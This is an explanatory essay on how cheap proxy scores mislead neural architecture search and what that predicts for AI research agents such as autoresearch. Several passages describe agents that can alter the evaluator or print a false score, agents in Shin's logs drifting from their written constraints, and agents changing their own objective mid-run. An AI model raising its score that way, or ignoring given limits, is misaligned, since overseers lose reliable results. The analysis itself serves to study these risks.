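# What proxy failures in neural architecture search predict about AI systems that run machine-learning research

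## Architecture search, AI research agents and cheap evaluation

Neural architecture search (NAS) is the automated design of neural networks. A program proposes a design, estimates how well the network would perform, uses the estimate to choose the next proposal, and returns the best design found after hundreds or thousands of tries. *Neural Architecture Search* (White, Safari and colleagues, 2022) traces the idea to the late 1980s, but it drew little attention before Zoph and Le's *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2016). Research agents, a newer kind of program, work in a similar way. They are language-model systems that propose, code, run and select machine-learning experiments, and many of them keep whatever improves a fast automatic score. NAS researchers have spent a decade measuring when such scores mislead. How far their findings apply to agents depends on how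 similar the two processes are.

### The three parts of an architecture search

Elsken, Metzen and Hutter (2019), in *Neural Architecture Search*, divide any NAS method into a search space, a search method and a way of estimating performance. The search space is the set of candidates that the search can propose. It can hold a few thousand designs or far more than anyone could list. In the space that Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues (2017) built for *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition*, a candidate is a pair of small modules, called cells, which the program stacks many times to make a network. Each cell has five blocks, and for each block the search picks two inputs, two operations from a list of thirteen, and a way to combine the results. White and colleagues count about 10<sup>35</sup> architectures in this space.

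The search method determines which candidates to try. Zoph and Le used a small neural network, the controller, which wrote out a design one setting at a time. It became more likely to produce designs like those that had scored well. Other groups have used evolution, Bayesian optimization or random sampling.

The third part, evaluation, needs some vocabulary. A network learns by adjusting its weights to reduce its training loss, a number that measures how wrong its predictions are on the training set. One pass through the training set is an epoch. Since a network can memorize its training examples, researchers set aside a validation set, which they use to compare candidates, and a test set, which they save for the end. The test set has to stay out of every choice along the way; otherwise it is just a second validation set. White and colleagues write the whole problem as

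$$\min_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}(w^*(a), a) \quad \text{where} \quad w^*(a) = \operatorname{argmin}_w \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(w, a).$$

The goal is to find the architecture *a* in the search space with the lowest validation loss once training has found its best weights *w\**. The second half of the formula takes the most compute because each candidate needs its own training run.

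Zoph and Le ran their architecture search on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small images in ten categories. They used 45,000 images for training, 5,000 for validation and 10,000 for testing. Each candidate trained for 50 epochs, and its reward depended on its best validation accuracy in the last five. After 12,800 candidates, they took the one with the highest validation accuracy, tuned its training settings, trained it to convergence and measured its test accuracy once.

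The controller in this search had two layers of 35 units and took almost no compute to run. Nearly all the compute went to training candidates, 800 at a time on 800 GPUs. Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues report that the search lasted 28 days, which makes 22,400 GPU-days, or about 61 years on a single GPU. (Their footnote mislabels the figure as GPU-hours, as does the comparison table in *NSGA-Net* (2018), a paper on a later search method.) The compute needed for a search then fell quickly. By 2019, *Searching for A Robust Neural Architecture in Four GPU Hours* described a variant of its GDAS method that finished a search in under four hours on one GPU.

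| Search | Hardware and time | GPU-days |
|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le | 800 GPUs, 28 days | 22,400 |
| AmoebaNet | 450 GPUs, about 7 days | about 3,150 |
| NASNet (Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues) | 500 GPUs, 4 days | 2,000 |
| DARTS | 1 GPU, 1.5 to 4 days | 1.5 to 4 |
| ENAS | 1 GPU, under 16 hours | under 0.7 |
| GDAS, fastest variant | 1 GPU, under 4 hours | under 0.2 |

The GPUs differ in speed, so only order-of-magnitude differences are meaningful. The last row is about five orders of magnitude lower than the first, mostly because less compute went to each candidate.

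Spending less means measuring something else. The target of a search is the result one wants, such as accuracy after full training, at full scale, on unseen data. A proxy is a cheaper measurement that takes the target's place when the search ranks candidates. Even Zoph and Le's 50 epochs were a proxy, since the winner went on to train for longer with better settings. Later methods went much further, in four main ways:

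- Weight sharing trains one large network, a supernet, that contains every candidate as a part, and scores each candidate with the weights it inherits.
- Zero-cost metrics are scores that a program computes from an untrained network, usually with one small batch of data.
- Shorter training stops each candidate after a few epochs.
- Smaller models or data shrink the network, the dataset or the images.

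Searches often combine these shortcuts. Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues searched for cells on CIFAR-10, which they called a "proxy dataset", then stacked more copies of the best cell to classify ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. The design reached 82.7% accuracy on ImageNet, a record among published results. *Multi-objective Neural Architecture Search with Almost No Training* (2020) scored its candidates as networks with 5 layers and 10 channels, using hardly any training, and trained only the chosen designs with 20 layers and 34 channels.

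This can work even when the proxy score is inaccurate. Elsken and colleagues point out that proxies usually underestimate final performance, which does no harm as long as they rank the candidates in the right order. They add that the ranking can change dramatically when the proxy evaluation differs too much from the full one.

### One cycle of a research agent

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who now works independently, released *autoresearch*, a small program that gives a coding agent a real language-model training setup and lets it experiment overnight (Karpathy, 2026). The program has three main files. `prepare.py` holds the data pipeline, the evaluation function and the fixed constants, and nobody is supposed to edit it during a run. `train.py` contains the model, the optimizer and the training loop, and the agent may change any of it. `program.md` contains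 the agent's instructions, which the human writes.

A cycle goes as follows.

1. The agent looks at the current code and makes one change to `train.py`. It might add layers, alter the attention pattern, raise a learning rate or replace part of the optimizer.
2. It saves the change and runs the script, which trains a fresh model for exactly five minutes, not counting start-up and compilation.
3. The script measures the trained model on a fixed validation file and prints the score.
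4. If the score improved, the edited file becomes the new starting point. If not, the agent restores the old version. Either way it logs the attempt as kept, discarded or crashed, and starts again.

This gives about twelve experiments an hour, or a hundred in a night. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Research* (Shen, Yi and colleagues, 2026) formally states the acceptance rule, under which the loop accepts a patch if and only if it lowers the validation score, however small the improvement.

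The score is validation bits per byte, or val_bpb, and lower is better. A language model reads text as tokens, short pieces of a few characters each, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. If $p_i$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and $b_i$ is that token's length in bytes, then

$$\text{val\_bpb} = \frac{\sum_i -\ln p_i}{\ln 2 \cdot \sum_i b_i}.$$

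The numerator is the model's total loss on the validation text. Dividing by ln 2 converts the loss to bits, and dividing by the number of bytes makes scores comparable between models with different tokenizers. At a score of 1, encoding text with the model takes an average of one bit per byte, compared with eight bits in plain storage.

The program fixes the training time rather than the number of epochs or steps because the agent can change how fast the model runs. The *karpathy/autoresearch Reference Guide* (2026), a walk-through of the code, says the experiments therefore test what learns best on this machine in five minutes. A change can improve the score by letting the model process more text in that time or by helping it learn more from each piece of text. Karpathy warns that the fixed time also makes scores from different hardware incomparable.

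The gains are small in absolute terms. In a run on one H100 GPU that *Large Discovery Models* (2026) used as a baseline, the plain loop started at 1.0069 and levelled off at about 0.9767 after some 255 experiments. That is a 3% improvement. Spread over even ten accepted changes, it comes to 0.003 apiece. (The more elaborate search system that the paper introduces got down to 0.9342 on the same five-minute schedule, so the plateau belonged to the search and not to the task.)

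Whether val_bpb is a proxy depends on the goal. It is very nearly the target for someone who needs the best model that a particular GPU can train in five minutes. But Kahn (2026), in *'The Karpathy Loop'*, quotes Karpathy as expecting AI laboratories to have agents tune small models and then "promote the most promising ideas to increasingly larger scales", and reports that Karpathy's own agent-found changes also sped up the training of a larger model. When the goal is to improve larger models, the score is a proxy in two ways, because the run is short and the model is small (about 50 million parameters).

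### The two loops side by side

Critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered AutoML, the field of automated machine learning that includes NAS. According to Kahn, he replied that the NAS of earlier years was "totally useless by comparison", because in his system a language model writes arbitrary code and learns from earlier experiments. Both sides can be right, since Karpathy's reply concerns how the loop proposes candidates, while the critics' point holds best for how it scores and selects them.

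| | Zoph and Le's search | autoresearch |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | a list of layer settings | an edited training script |
| What proposes it | a small recurrent network | a general-purpose coding agent |
| Cheap score | validation accuracy after 50 epochs | val_bpb after five minutes |
| Use of the score | reward for the controller; highest score wins | keep the edit if the score improves |
| Candidates tried | 12,800 | about 100 a night |
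| Check on fresh data | test set, once | none built in |

Architecture search and AI research agents both try many candidates, score each with one number that takes little compute to obtain, and select the best. Agents can also run about as many experiments as an architecture search. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (Li, 2026) analyzes 10,469 experiments that two language-model agents ran over 27 days, selecting on validation score throughout. Zoph and Le's total was similar.

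The same score can guide both kinds of search. In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) extracted 14 numerical and categorical settings from the autoresearch script and let classical optimizers tune them, with the same five-minute val_bpb as the objective. The best classical method lowered the score from about 0.991 to 0.9768, averaged over three runs. An agent that used Claude Opus 4.6 to edit the code freely reached 0.9770. Stronger models have come out since, so the near-tie is weak evidence of which approach is ahead today, but it shows that a conventional optimizer and an agent can improve the same proxy by about the same amount.

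The differences are mostly on the agent's side of the loop, starting with what it can propose. A NAS program picks from options its designers wrote. In *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, Shin (2026) adapts autoresearch to economic forecasting and observes that "the searched object is therefore the code itself". An agent that searches over code can try ideas outside any predefined set of options, and presumably also has more ways to raise a score without improving anything else. Not every research agent has that freedom. Li's agents filled in structured configurations, with 108,000 possible combinations of the discrete choices.

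An agent can also reason about why a change works. Zoph and Le's controller received only one number per candidate. Li notes that a language model also has error messages from failed runs, general knowledge of machine learning from its training, and a record of which ideas came from which. An agent might expect, for example, that features from a video model will beat features from still images on a task about motion. Some systems store such reasoning. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (Jin, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents Arbor, which attaches a note to every result on why it supports or weakens the hypothesis behind it, and uses the notes to guide later proposals. In principle, such an agent could distrust an improvement that makes no sense. In plain autoresearch, however, the agent's explanation doesn't affect whether a change is accepted.

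In NAS, a human chooses the proxy before the search begins, but a research agent may change it partway through. During a campaign to improve a 30-billion-parameter model, the agents in *A-Evolve-Training* (2026) concluded that the measurement for their weakest domain was no longer informative, and changed what they were maximizing. *A-Evolve-Training* presents this as more important than its leaderboard result, while acknowledging that it comes from a single unreplicated campaign. The ability to change proxies presumably also allows an agent to abandon a good one.

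Finally, an agent may be able to affect the evaluator, whereas a list of layer settings cannot alter the code that computes its accuracy. In autoresearch, the editable script calls the evaluation function and prints the score that the agent reads, so the main safeguard against a false score is an instruction. Shin warns that written instructions "do not bind an agent the way executable code does". His own agents were told not to combine their assigned forecasting method with others, but according to the logs, they drifted toward combinations as gains became harder to find. The same instructions also encouraged radical ideas and the merging of near-misses, which partly conflicted with the ban.

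Designers have protected the final check with varying strictness. The agent instructions in *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026), which presents a system for building medical models, forbid using the test set to select or tune models, but this is again a written rule. Arbor keeps its development score separate from a held-out score and adopts a candidate only if the held-out score improves too. This is a real barrier, but the held-out score partly serves as a validation score because it is used to decide each adoption. Shin went furthest by assembling his final evaluation data only after the search had ended, so no agent could have found it in the working directory.

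Whether research agents repeat the proxy failures of NAS depends on what causes those failures. If the cause is selection itself, meaning picking the top candidates from a long list ranked by an imperfect score, then agents will have the same failures however good their proposals are. Their winners should lose part of their advantage under full evaluation, which measures the target or the closest feasible thing to it. If the cause is instead particular to NAS, such as sharing weights among thousands of candidates or searching spaces full of near-duplicates, then an agent that trains every candidate separately and writes its own code might avoid the failures. The agent's extra abilities could reduce the failures or add to them, since it may notice that a score is misleading, but it may also produce a misleading score if it has access to the evaluator.

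## What a rank correlation says about the candidate that wins

When a search returns its top-scoring candidate, that candidate's score is usually too high, because lucky measurements and quirks of the proxy help candidates reach the top. How much of the winner's lead remains after full evaluation depends on how well the proxy agrees with the target. NAS papers usually report that agreement as a rank correlation over many candidates. But a search returns only one candidate, and searches with the same rank correlation can return winners of very different quality.

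### Rank correlation and regret

Suppose a researcher fully trains five architectures and also ranks them with two proxies, P and Q.

| Architecture | Target accuracy | Target rank | Rank by P | Rank by Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 94.0% | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 93.7% | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 92.5% | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| D | 91.0% | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| E | 88.0% | 5 | 5 | 4 |

Spearman's rho measures how far each architecture moves between two rankings. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of architecture $i$, and there are $n$ architectures without ties, then

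$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

For proxy P the differences are 1, 1, 2, 0 and 0. Their squares add up to 6, so rho is 1 − 36/120 = 0.7.

Kendall's tau (τ) compares two rankings pair by pair. A pair of architectures is concordant if both rankings put the same one ahead, and discordant if they disagree. Tau is the number of concordant pairs minus the number of discordant pairs, divided by the total number of pairs. Five architectures make ten pairs, and the proxy P gets two of them wrong by putting C above both A and B, so tau is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. The chance that the proxy orders a random pair correctly is (1 + τ)/2, or 80% here.

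Proxy Q has the same rho and tau as P, because its squared differences also add up to 6 and it also gets two pairs wrong, C with D and C with E. A search using Q returns A, the best architecture, while a search using P returns C, which is 1.5 points less accurate. This loss is the regret, defined as the target value of the best candidate minus that of the candidate the proxy ranks first.

Top-k overlap is the share of the true best *k* candidates that are also in the proxy's top *k*. For *k* = 2, it is 1/2 for P and 1 for Q. Regret also has a top-k version, for searches that fully evaluate the proxy's top *k* candidates and keep the best. P's regret drops to zero at *k* = 2 because P ranks A second.

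The right measure depends on how the search uses the proxy. *TpuGraphs* (2023), a dataset for predicting the running time of machine-learning programs, reports both. When there are few configurations, a program can score them all and time the best-scoring ones on real hardware, so regret is the measure that matters. When there are too many to score, a search algorithm uses the score at every step to choose where to go next, so the order has to be right throughout. Autoresearch also relies on its score at every step, since each comparison determines which code the next edit starts from.

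Real proxies show the same gap between correlation and regret. In *Loss Functions for Predictor-based Neural Architecture Search*, Ji, Feng and colleagues (2025) studied predictors, which are small models that estimate an architecture's accuracy from its description. They trained each predictor on 1% of NAS-Bench-201, a table of results for all 15,625 architectures in a small search space, and then used it to rank the whole space. For each predictor, they recorded the best true rank among its ten highest-ranked architectures.

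| Predictor | Training loss | Kendall's tau | Best true rank in its top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network | squared error | 0.43 | 251 |
| Simple network | weighted ranking | 0.43 | 113 |
| Transformer | squared error | 0.62 | 147 |
| Transformer | weighted ranking | 0.65 | 4 |
| Transformer | whole-list ranking | 0.68 | 22 |

Ji and colleagues found that the weighted loss, which penalizes mistakes about good architectures more heavily, gave the best picks with the Transformer, although another loss had a higher tau. More training data usually raised tau but sometimes made the top picks worse.

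Laube and Zell (2021), in *Conditional super-network weights*, found a similar result in supernets. When they made each operation's weights depend on the operation before it, the score of the supernet's top-ranked architecture rose from about 0.7 to 0.8, on a scale where 0 is the average architecture and 1 is the best. The rank correlation, tau, hardly changed.

Yu, Ranftl and Salzmann (2021), in *An Analysis of Super-Net Heuristics in Weight-Sharing NAS*, describe an extreme case in which a proxy orders the best tenth of architectures perfectly and shuffles the rest. The search would always return the best architecture, yet they put tau close to 0. If the best tenth all stayed above the others, tau would be 0.19. They add that this case virtually never occurred in their experiments, where the errors were spread evenly over the ranking. A low tau is therefore usually a bad sign for the search,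 but judging how bad requires checking the architectures the proxy ranks highest.

### The selection formula

A simple model shows what a given correlation is worth on average. Suppose that proxy score and target both follow a normal distribution across candidates, and rescale each to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Let *r* be the ordinary linear correlation between them. In this model rho and tau are just other ways of expressing *r*:

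$$\rho = \frac{6}{\pi}\arcsin\frac{r}{2}, \qquad \tau = \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin r.$$

An *r* of 0.5 thus corresponds to a rho of 0.48 and a tau of 0.33, so it matters which of them a paper reports. (Xu, Hou and colleagues (2010), in *Comparison of Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau*, analyze how well each serves as an estimate of *r*, including in data with outliers.)

The target *T* of a candidate with proxy score *P* is then

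$$T = rP + \sqrt{1-r^2}\,E,$$

where *E* is everything about the target that the proxy misses. *E* is independent of *P* and averages 0. Now let a search score *n* random candidates and take the one with the highest *P*. Choosing by *P* reveals nothing about *E*, so *E* still averages 0 in the winner, and

$$\mathbb{E}[T_{\text{winner}}] = r\,m_n,$$

where $m_n$ is the expected maximum of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution. The table gives the results in standard deviations above the average candidate. Its last column shows how many random candidates someone would have to evaluate fully, keeping the best, to match the search with *r* = 0.5.

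| Candidates scored | Winner's proxy score | Winner's target, r = 0.5 | Winner's target, r = 0.8 | Equivalent full evaluations, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 1.23 | 3 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 2.01 | 6 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 2.59 | 12 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.93 | 3.08 | 23 |

With a correlation of 0.5 and 1,000 candidates, the winner's proxy score is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, but its target score is only 1.62 above. Fully evaluating 12 random candidates and picking the best would do as well, so a proxy this weak saves compute only if one proxy evaluation takes less than about 1.2% of the compute of a full one. Running ten times as many proxy evaluations only about doubles the number of full evaluations needed to match them.

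Checking several top candidates helps much more. In the same model, fully evaluating the ten highest-scoring candidates out of 1,000 and keeping the best gives a target value of about 2.7. Random selection would need more than 150 full evaluations to match that.

### The optimizer's curse

The gap between 3.24 and 1.62 is an example of an effect that *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes in business decisions. In the paper's simplest case, an analyst has unbiased estimates of three options that are all worth 0, and each estimate has a normal error with standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so anyone who picks that option and believes the estimate will be disappointed by 0.85 on average, even though each estimate is unbiased.

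The disappointment shrinks when the options differ in true value, because luck then has less influence on which one wins. But it shrinks more slowly than the original paper reported. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) changes the expected disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54 when the true values are one unit apart. At that separation, the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time. So a search can choose correctly most of the time and still report scores that are much too high.

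*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistics blog post, points out that the curse affects the estimate and not the choice. If all the scores are equally reliable, picking the top scorer is still the best available decision, but taking its score at face value is a mistake. Smith and Winkler's Bayesian remedy is to treat each score as noisy evidence and pull it toward the average. In the normal model this means multiplying by *r*, which turns the winner's 3.24 into 1.62. The correction leaves the order unchanged if every score is equally noisy, but it can change the winner if some are noisier than others, because an unreliable high score shrinks more than a reliable one that is slightly lower.

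### Range restriction

A correlation measured over a whole search space also overstates how well the proxy separates good candidates from each other. Take only the top tenth by proxy score. Within that group, the variance of the proxy score is about 0.17 instead of 1, while the part of the target that the proxy misses varies as much as before. If *s* is the standard deviation of the proxy score within the group (here 0.41), the correlation there is

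$$r' = \frac{r s}{\sqrt{r^2 s^2 + 1 - r^2}}.$$

An overall correlation of 0.8 falls to 0.48 among the top tenth of candidates and to 0.38 among the top hundredth. A correlation of 0.5 falls to 0.23 in the top tenth. The proxy's errors stay the same size, but the candidates within these groups are closer in quality, so the errors change more of the ranking.

Measurements on supernets show the same pattern. Ning, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Efficient Performance Estimators of Neural Architectures*, found that in four of five search spaces, supernets were better at recognizing the worst 5% of architectures than the best 5%. Laube and Zell made NAS-Bench-201 harder in steps by removing weak operations. On their scale from average to best, the ordinary supernet's pick fell from 0.7 in the full space to 0.61 without the "zero" operation, which blocks a connection, and to 0.53 when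 only convolutions remained. The narrower range of accuracies is not the only cause of the fall, because the supernets in the smaller spaces also had different operations to learn. A poor pick also lost less accuracy in the smaller spaces. With only convolutions, a random architecture already averaged 93.2% accuracy, and the supernet's pick reached 93.6%.

An agent loop like autoresearch usually compares an edited script with the version it came from, and late in a run both are near the best found so far. A correlation from a random sample of training scripts would therefore overstate how reliably the loop accepts good edits. In a related test, Ji and colleagues evaluated predictors on architectures that each differed by one change from one of ten starting designs, which they describe as the harder setting.

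### A score too coarse to separate the best

Range restriction is worse when the score has few possible values. This is a problem for current benchmarks of AI agents, most of which grade each task as pass or fail. In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) re-scored released runs from eight of these benchmarks to see what information this grading loses. They grouped agents into tiers, sets of agents that a significance test cannot distinguish.

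On SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix real software bugs, the top ten spanned 19.2 percentage points and three tiers in September 2024. By September 2026 they spanned 3.6 points and formed a single tier. Agents next to each other in the ranking were typically 0.2 to 0.4 points apart, but stricter tests rejected 17.7% of the median agent's passing solutions. Among the top 30 agents, the stricter tests reversed 8 of the 18 neighboring pairs whose scores had differed, and tau between the old and new rankings was only 0.51. Deleting the same share of passes at random reversed about as many pairs, so the original order of neighbors was mostly noise.

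A pass/fail score can also stop separating the top models while they still have room to improve on the tasks. ALE-Bench consists of 40 programming contests with numerical scores, which split its top ten models into three tiers. Dong and colleagues re-scored the same runs by whether they matched the median human contestant. This put the top ten in one tier, although nearly half of all runs beat that contestant. Requiring runs to match the contest winner instead split the newest models into two tiers but gave 89% of the older ones zero on every task.

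What worked was graded credit with room above the human reference. Dong and colleagues score a run by

$$\frac{\log(J/J_{\text{base}})}{\log(J_{\text{ref}}/J_{\text{base}})},$$

where *J* is the measured quantity, such as a contest score, $J_{\text{base}}$ is a weak baseline and $J_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference. They limit the result to between 0 and 3, so that no single task dominates the average. This restored the three tiers. It did not help everywhere: on MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions where pass/fail still separated the top ten into four tiers, the graded score gave three.

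When the best candidates tie, a search has to pick one of them at random. NAS researchers can often avoid this by using a finer score. When Ning and colleagues ranked architectures in DARTS, a large search space, by the supernet's loss instead of its accuracy, tau rose from 0.38 to 0.51. The share of the predicted top 5% that were truly in the top 5% rose from 14% to 31%. Autoresearch's val_bpb is already a loss and can be computed to many decimals, so ties aren't a problem, though the later decimals may be noise.

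### When more search lowers the target

In the normal model, more search raises the winner's expected target value as long as *r* is above zero, because the expected maximum $m_n$ grows with every added candidate and $r\,m_n$ grows with it. A weak proxy wastes compute and overstates how good its winners are, but the winners still get better on average as the search grows. If full evaluations show the target falling while the proxy improves, a low correlation cannot be the whole explanation, and at least one of the model's assumptions must be wrong.

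One possibility is a curved relation. Suppose the target is $P - P^2/4$, where $P$ is the proxy score, with no noise. The target rises with the proxy score up to 2 and falls after that. Only about 2% of candidates score above 2, so the overall correlation is still high, at 0.94. But the winner's expected target peaks at about 0.94 with some 30 candidates, then falls to 0.58 with 1,000 and 0.12 with 10,000. A random sample would show little of this decline because it would contain few candidates from the range where the search ends up.

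A small subgroup of candidates can have the same effect. Suppose one candidate in a hundred gets an unbeatable proxy score from something that harms the target. A search over 10 candidates has a 10% chance of including at least one of them, a search over 100 has a 63% chance, and a search over 1,000 is almost certain to include one. If the subgroup's highest proxy scorers are also its worst on the target, the winner's target value keeps falling as the search grows.

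Finally, the proxy's errors may be heavy-tailed, with extreme errors much more common than under a normal distribution. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) mainly studies the training of language models with learned rewards, but two of its theorems apply to any selection by threshold. They assume that the proxy equals the target plus an independent error, and they consider only candidates whose proxy score exceeds a threshold, as that threshold rises without limit.

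- If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the target, the average target of the remaining candidates returns to the average of all candidates. The whole benefit of selection disappears.
- If the error has a light tail, as a normal error does, and the target has no upper limit, the average target rises without bound.

With heavy-tailed errors, an extreme score most likely comes from an ordinary candidate with an enormous error. With normal errors, it usually takes both a good candidate and a lucky error. The winner can be worse on average than a random pick only if the errors depend on the target, because with independent errors of any shape, a better candidate always has a better chance of passing the threshold.

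Kwa and colleagues also show that unbiased, light-tailed errors are not enough if some candidates have noisier scores than others. In their example, the proxy is exact for candidates more than one standard deviation from the average and noisy for those in between. The highest scores then go mostly to mediocre candidates with lucky errors. By direct calculation, the average target is about 0.74 for candidates scoring above 1 but only about 0.34 for those scoring above 3. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit for extreme thresholds as 0. It is actually 1, the top of the noisy range, but the target still stops growing with the proxy.)

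Ordinary measurement error in architecture search is light-tailed. Zoph and Le measured accuracy on 5,000 validation images, which gives a nearly normal error of about 0.4 percentage points for a network that is 93% accurate. An agent that edits its own training script can introduce much larger errors. A bug that leaks validation text into training, or prints the wrong number, could improve the reported val_bpb by many times the roughly 0.003 that a typical accepted change brings.

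### Four kinds of Goodhart's law

These failures are all examples of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people optimize it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak version, where optimizing the measure further is useless for the true goal, from a strong version, where it is harmful. They prove that the tail of the distribution of the gap between measure and goal determines which version holds.

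Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, instead sort the failures by cause into four variants. The first corresponds to the normal model itself, and the other three to different ways of departing from it.

| Variant | What goes wrong | Condition in a search | Effect of more search on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting high scores also selects lucky errors | Any imperfect proxy | Keeps rising with normal errors; can fall back to the average with heavy-tailed ones |
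| Extremal | Selection reaches candidates for which the usual relation fails | A curved relation, or a subgroup where proxy and target oppose each other | Can fall, even below the average |
| Causal | Someone changes the score, or something that influences it, and breaks its link with the goal | Edits that act on the score directly | Can stall or fall while the proxy improves |
| Adversarial | Another agent with different goals exploits the measure | A proposer that aims at the score and not at the target | Can fall |

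Manheim and Garrabrant call the regressional variant unavoidable because every inexact measure has it. It is also the easiest to handle, since the correction for the optimizer's curse predicts its size. The extremal variant is harder to anticipate. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of AI agents, compares the regressional variant to interpolation and the extremal variant to extrapolation, and notes that extremal failures can involve a sharp change with little or no warning.

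The regressional and extremal variants can arise from selection alone, so both can affect a program that picks from a fixed list of architectures. The causal variant requires an intervention. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a teacher who changes students' grades, which raises the measure without teaching the students anything. An agent with access to its evaluator could raise its own score in the same way, by accident or on purpose.

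The selection formula can help distinguish these cases. If regressional error is the only problem and the normal model roughly holds, a winner should keep about a fraction *r* of its standardized lead under full evaluation. A single winner may keep less by chance. If winners keep less on average, and the shortfall grows with the length of the search, the proxy probably has one of the other problems.

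## Weight-sharing supernets

Because all candidates in a supernet share its weights, a candidate's score depends partly on how training went for the others. Depending on the search space, this either barely changes the ranking of candidates or makes it useless. In one family of methods, searching for longer raised the scores but produced worse networks.

### Training and scoring

Single-path one-shot training, a simple and widely used scheme, samples one architecture per batch of training data. Laube and Zell illustrate it with a supernet of three layers and four possible operations in each, which makes 64 candidates. The label (2,4,1) means operation 2 in the first layer, 4 in the second and 1 in the third.

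1. The program takes a batch of training images and picks one operation per layer at random, for example (1,2,2).
2. It runs the batch through that path, computes the loss and updates only the weights on the path.
3. It repeats this with new batches and new random paths, such as (2,4,1) and then (2,3,4).
4. When training ends, it scores a candidate by switching on that candidate's path and measuring accuracy on the validation set, without further training.
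5. It trains the best-scoring candidate, or the best few, from scratch.

The result of step 5 is the candidate's stand-alone accuracy, which is the target that the supernet score replaces. Ordinary search finds separate weights *w\*(a)* for each architecture *a*. A supernet finds a single set of weights *W* that works best on average:

$$W^* = \operatorname{argmin}_W \; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \mathcal{A}}\left[\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(W, a)\right].$$

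Most candidates never get a training step of their own. In *To Share or Not To Share*, Pourchot, Ducarouge and Sigaud (2020) trained supernets for 67,824 steps (432 epochs of 157 batches) on spaces of up to about 400,000 architectures. In the largest space, at least five in six candidates therefore received scores based entirely on weights trained as parts of other networks.

Supernet scores also need a correction for batch normalization. Many image networks contain batch normalization layers, which rescale signals using running averages collected during training. In a supernet, these averages mix the signals of many architectures and fit none of them. When Yu, Ranftl and Salzmann used the running averages, many candidates scored about 10%, the accuracy of random guessing among ten categories. Pourchot and colleagues recomputed the averages for each candidate on four batches of data. This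 raised Spearman's rho between supernet scores and stand-alone accuracy from 0.08–0.34 to 0.46–0.71, depending on the search space. They suspect that skipping this step caused several earlier reports of poor correlations.

### Why candidates interfere

In Laube and Zell's example, each operation in the third layer has to work with the output of whichever of four operations is used in the second. That operation changes from batch to batch, so all four have to produce similar outputs for the third layer to be able to use them. A 7×7 convolution must then leave most of its capacity unused to match a 1×1 convolution. In the worst case, the weakest operation in a layer limits what every candidate can pass on.

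Recent work on transformers found a related effect. *TAS-LoRA* (2026) found that six networks drawn at random from one supernet had highly similar internal features despite their different architectures. To remedy this, it gives the networks small modules of their own on top of the shared weights. *GrowTAS* (2025) instead trains the small networks first and gradually adds larger ones. One variant then freezes the weights of the smallest networks so that tuning the large ones cannot change them.

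Interference also makes training harder. Yu, Ranftl and Salzmann plotted the loss surface of a supernet with 300 architectures and found it rougher than a single network's. Their supernets needed a learning rate of 0.025, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for stand-alone training. These effects would not matter if interference lowered every architecture's score by the same amount, because the ranking would stay the same.

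### How well supernets rank architectures

Yu, Sciuto and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search*, tested supernet rankings on a set of 32 recurrent cells for language modeling, small enough to train every cell from scratch. They trained each cell ten times, which took about 5,000 GPU-hours, and treated its average performance as its true performance. They then trained ten supernets on the same 32 cells. Kendall's tau between the supernet ranking and the true ranking averaged about zero and ranged from −0.12 to 0.28. In a typical run, the supernet ranked the sixth-best cell first.

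For image networks, they used NAS-Bench-101, a table of results for about 423,000 small architectures, and compared up to 200 architectures per run. With more nodes per cell, more architectures share each weight, and tau fell from 0.44 with three nodes to 0.31 with four, 0.21 with five and 0.20 with seven.

To find out how much this hurts a search, they ran two existing search methods, ENAS and NAO, ten times each with supernet scores, and again with the true accuracies from the table. With the true accuracies, the chance that the best of ten winners would beat the best of ten random architectures rose from 7% to 90% for ENAS and from 62% to 92% for NAO. The search methods had not changed, so the supernet scores caused most of the failure.

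Pourchot and colleagues found better correlations on the same benchmark, but a less clear benefit from using the supernet. They defined overlapping search spaces within NAS-Bench-101, trained five supernets on each, and compared the supernet scores of 1,000 random architectures with their stand-alone accuracies. They also used the supernet to choose architectures for full training, and compared the results with those of plain random search given the same total time, including the time spent on the supernet. The last two columns of the table give the difference in test accuracy, in percentage points.

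| Architectures in the space | Spearman's rho | Supernet's top pick, compared with random search | Best of its top ten, compared with random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.56 | 0.88 better | 0.24 better |
| With a residual connection | 0.71 | 0.22 better | 0.17 better |
| Without a residual connection | 0.46 | 0.54 better | 0.55 better |
| One node feeding the output | 0.68 | 1.37 better | 0.24 better |
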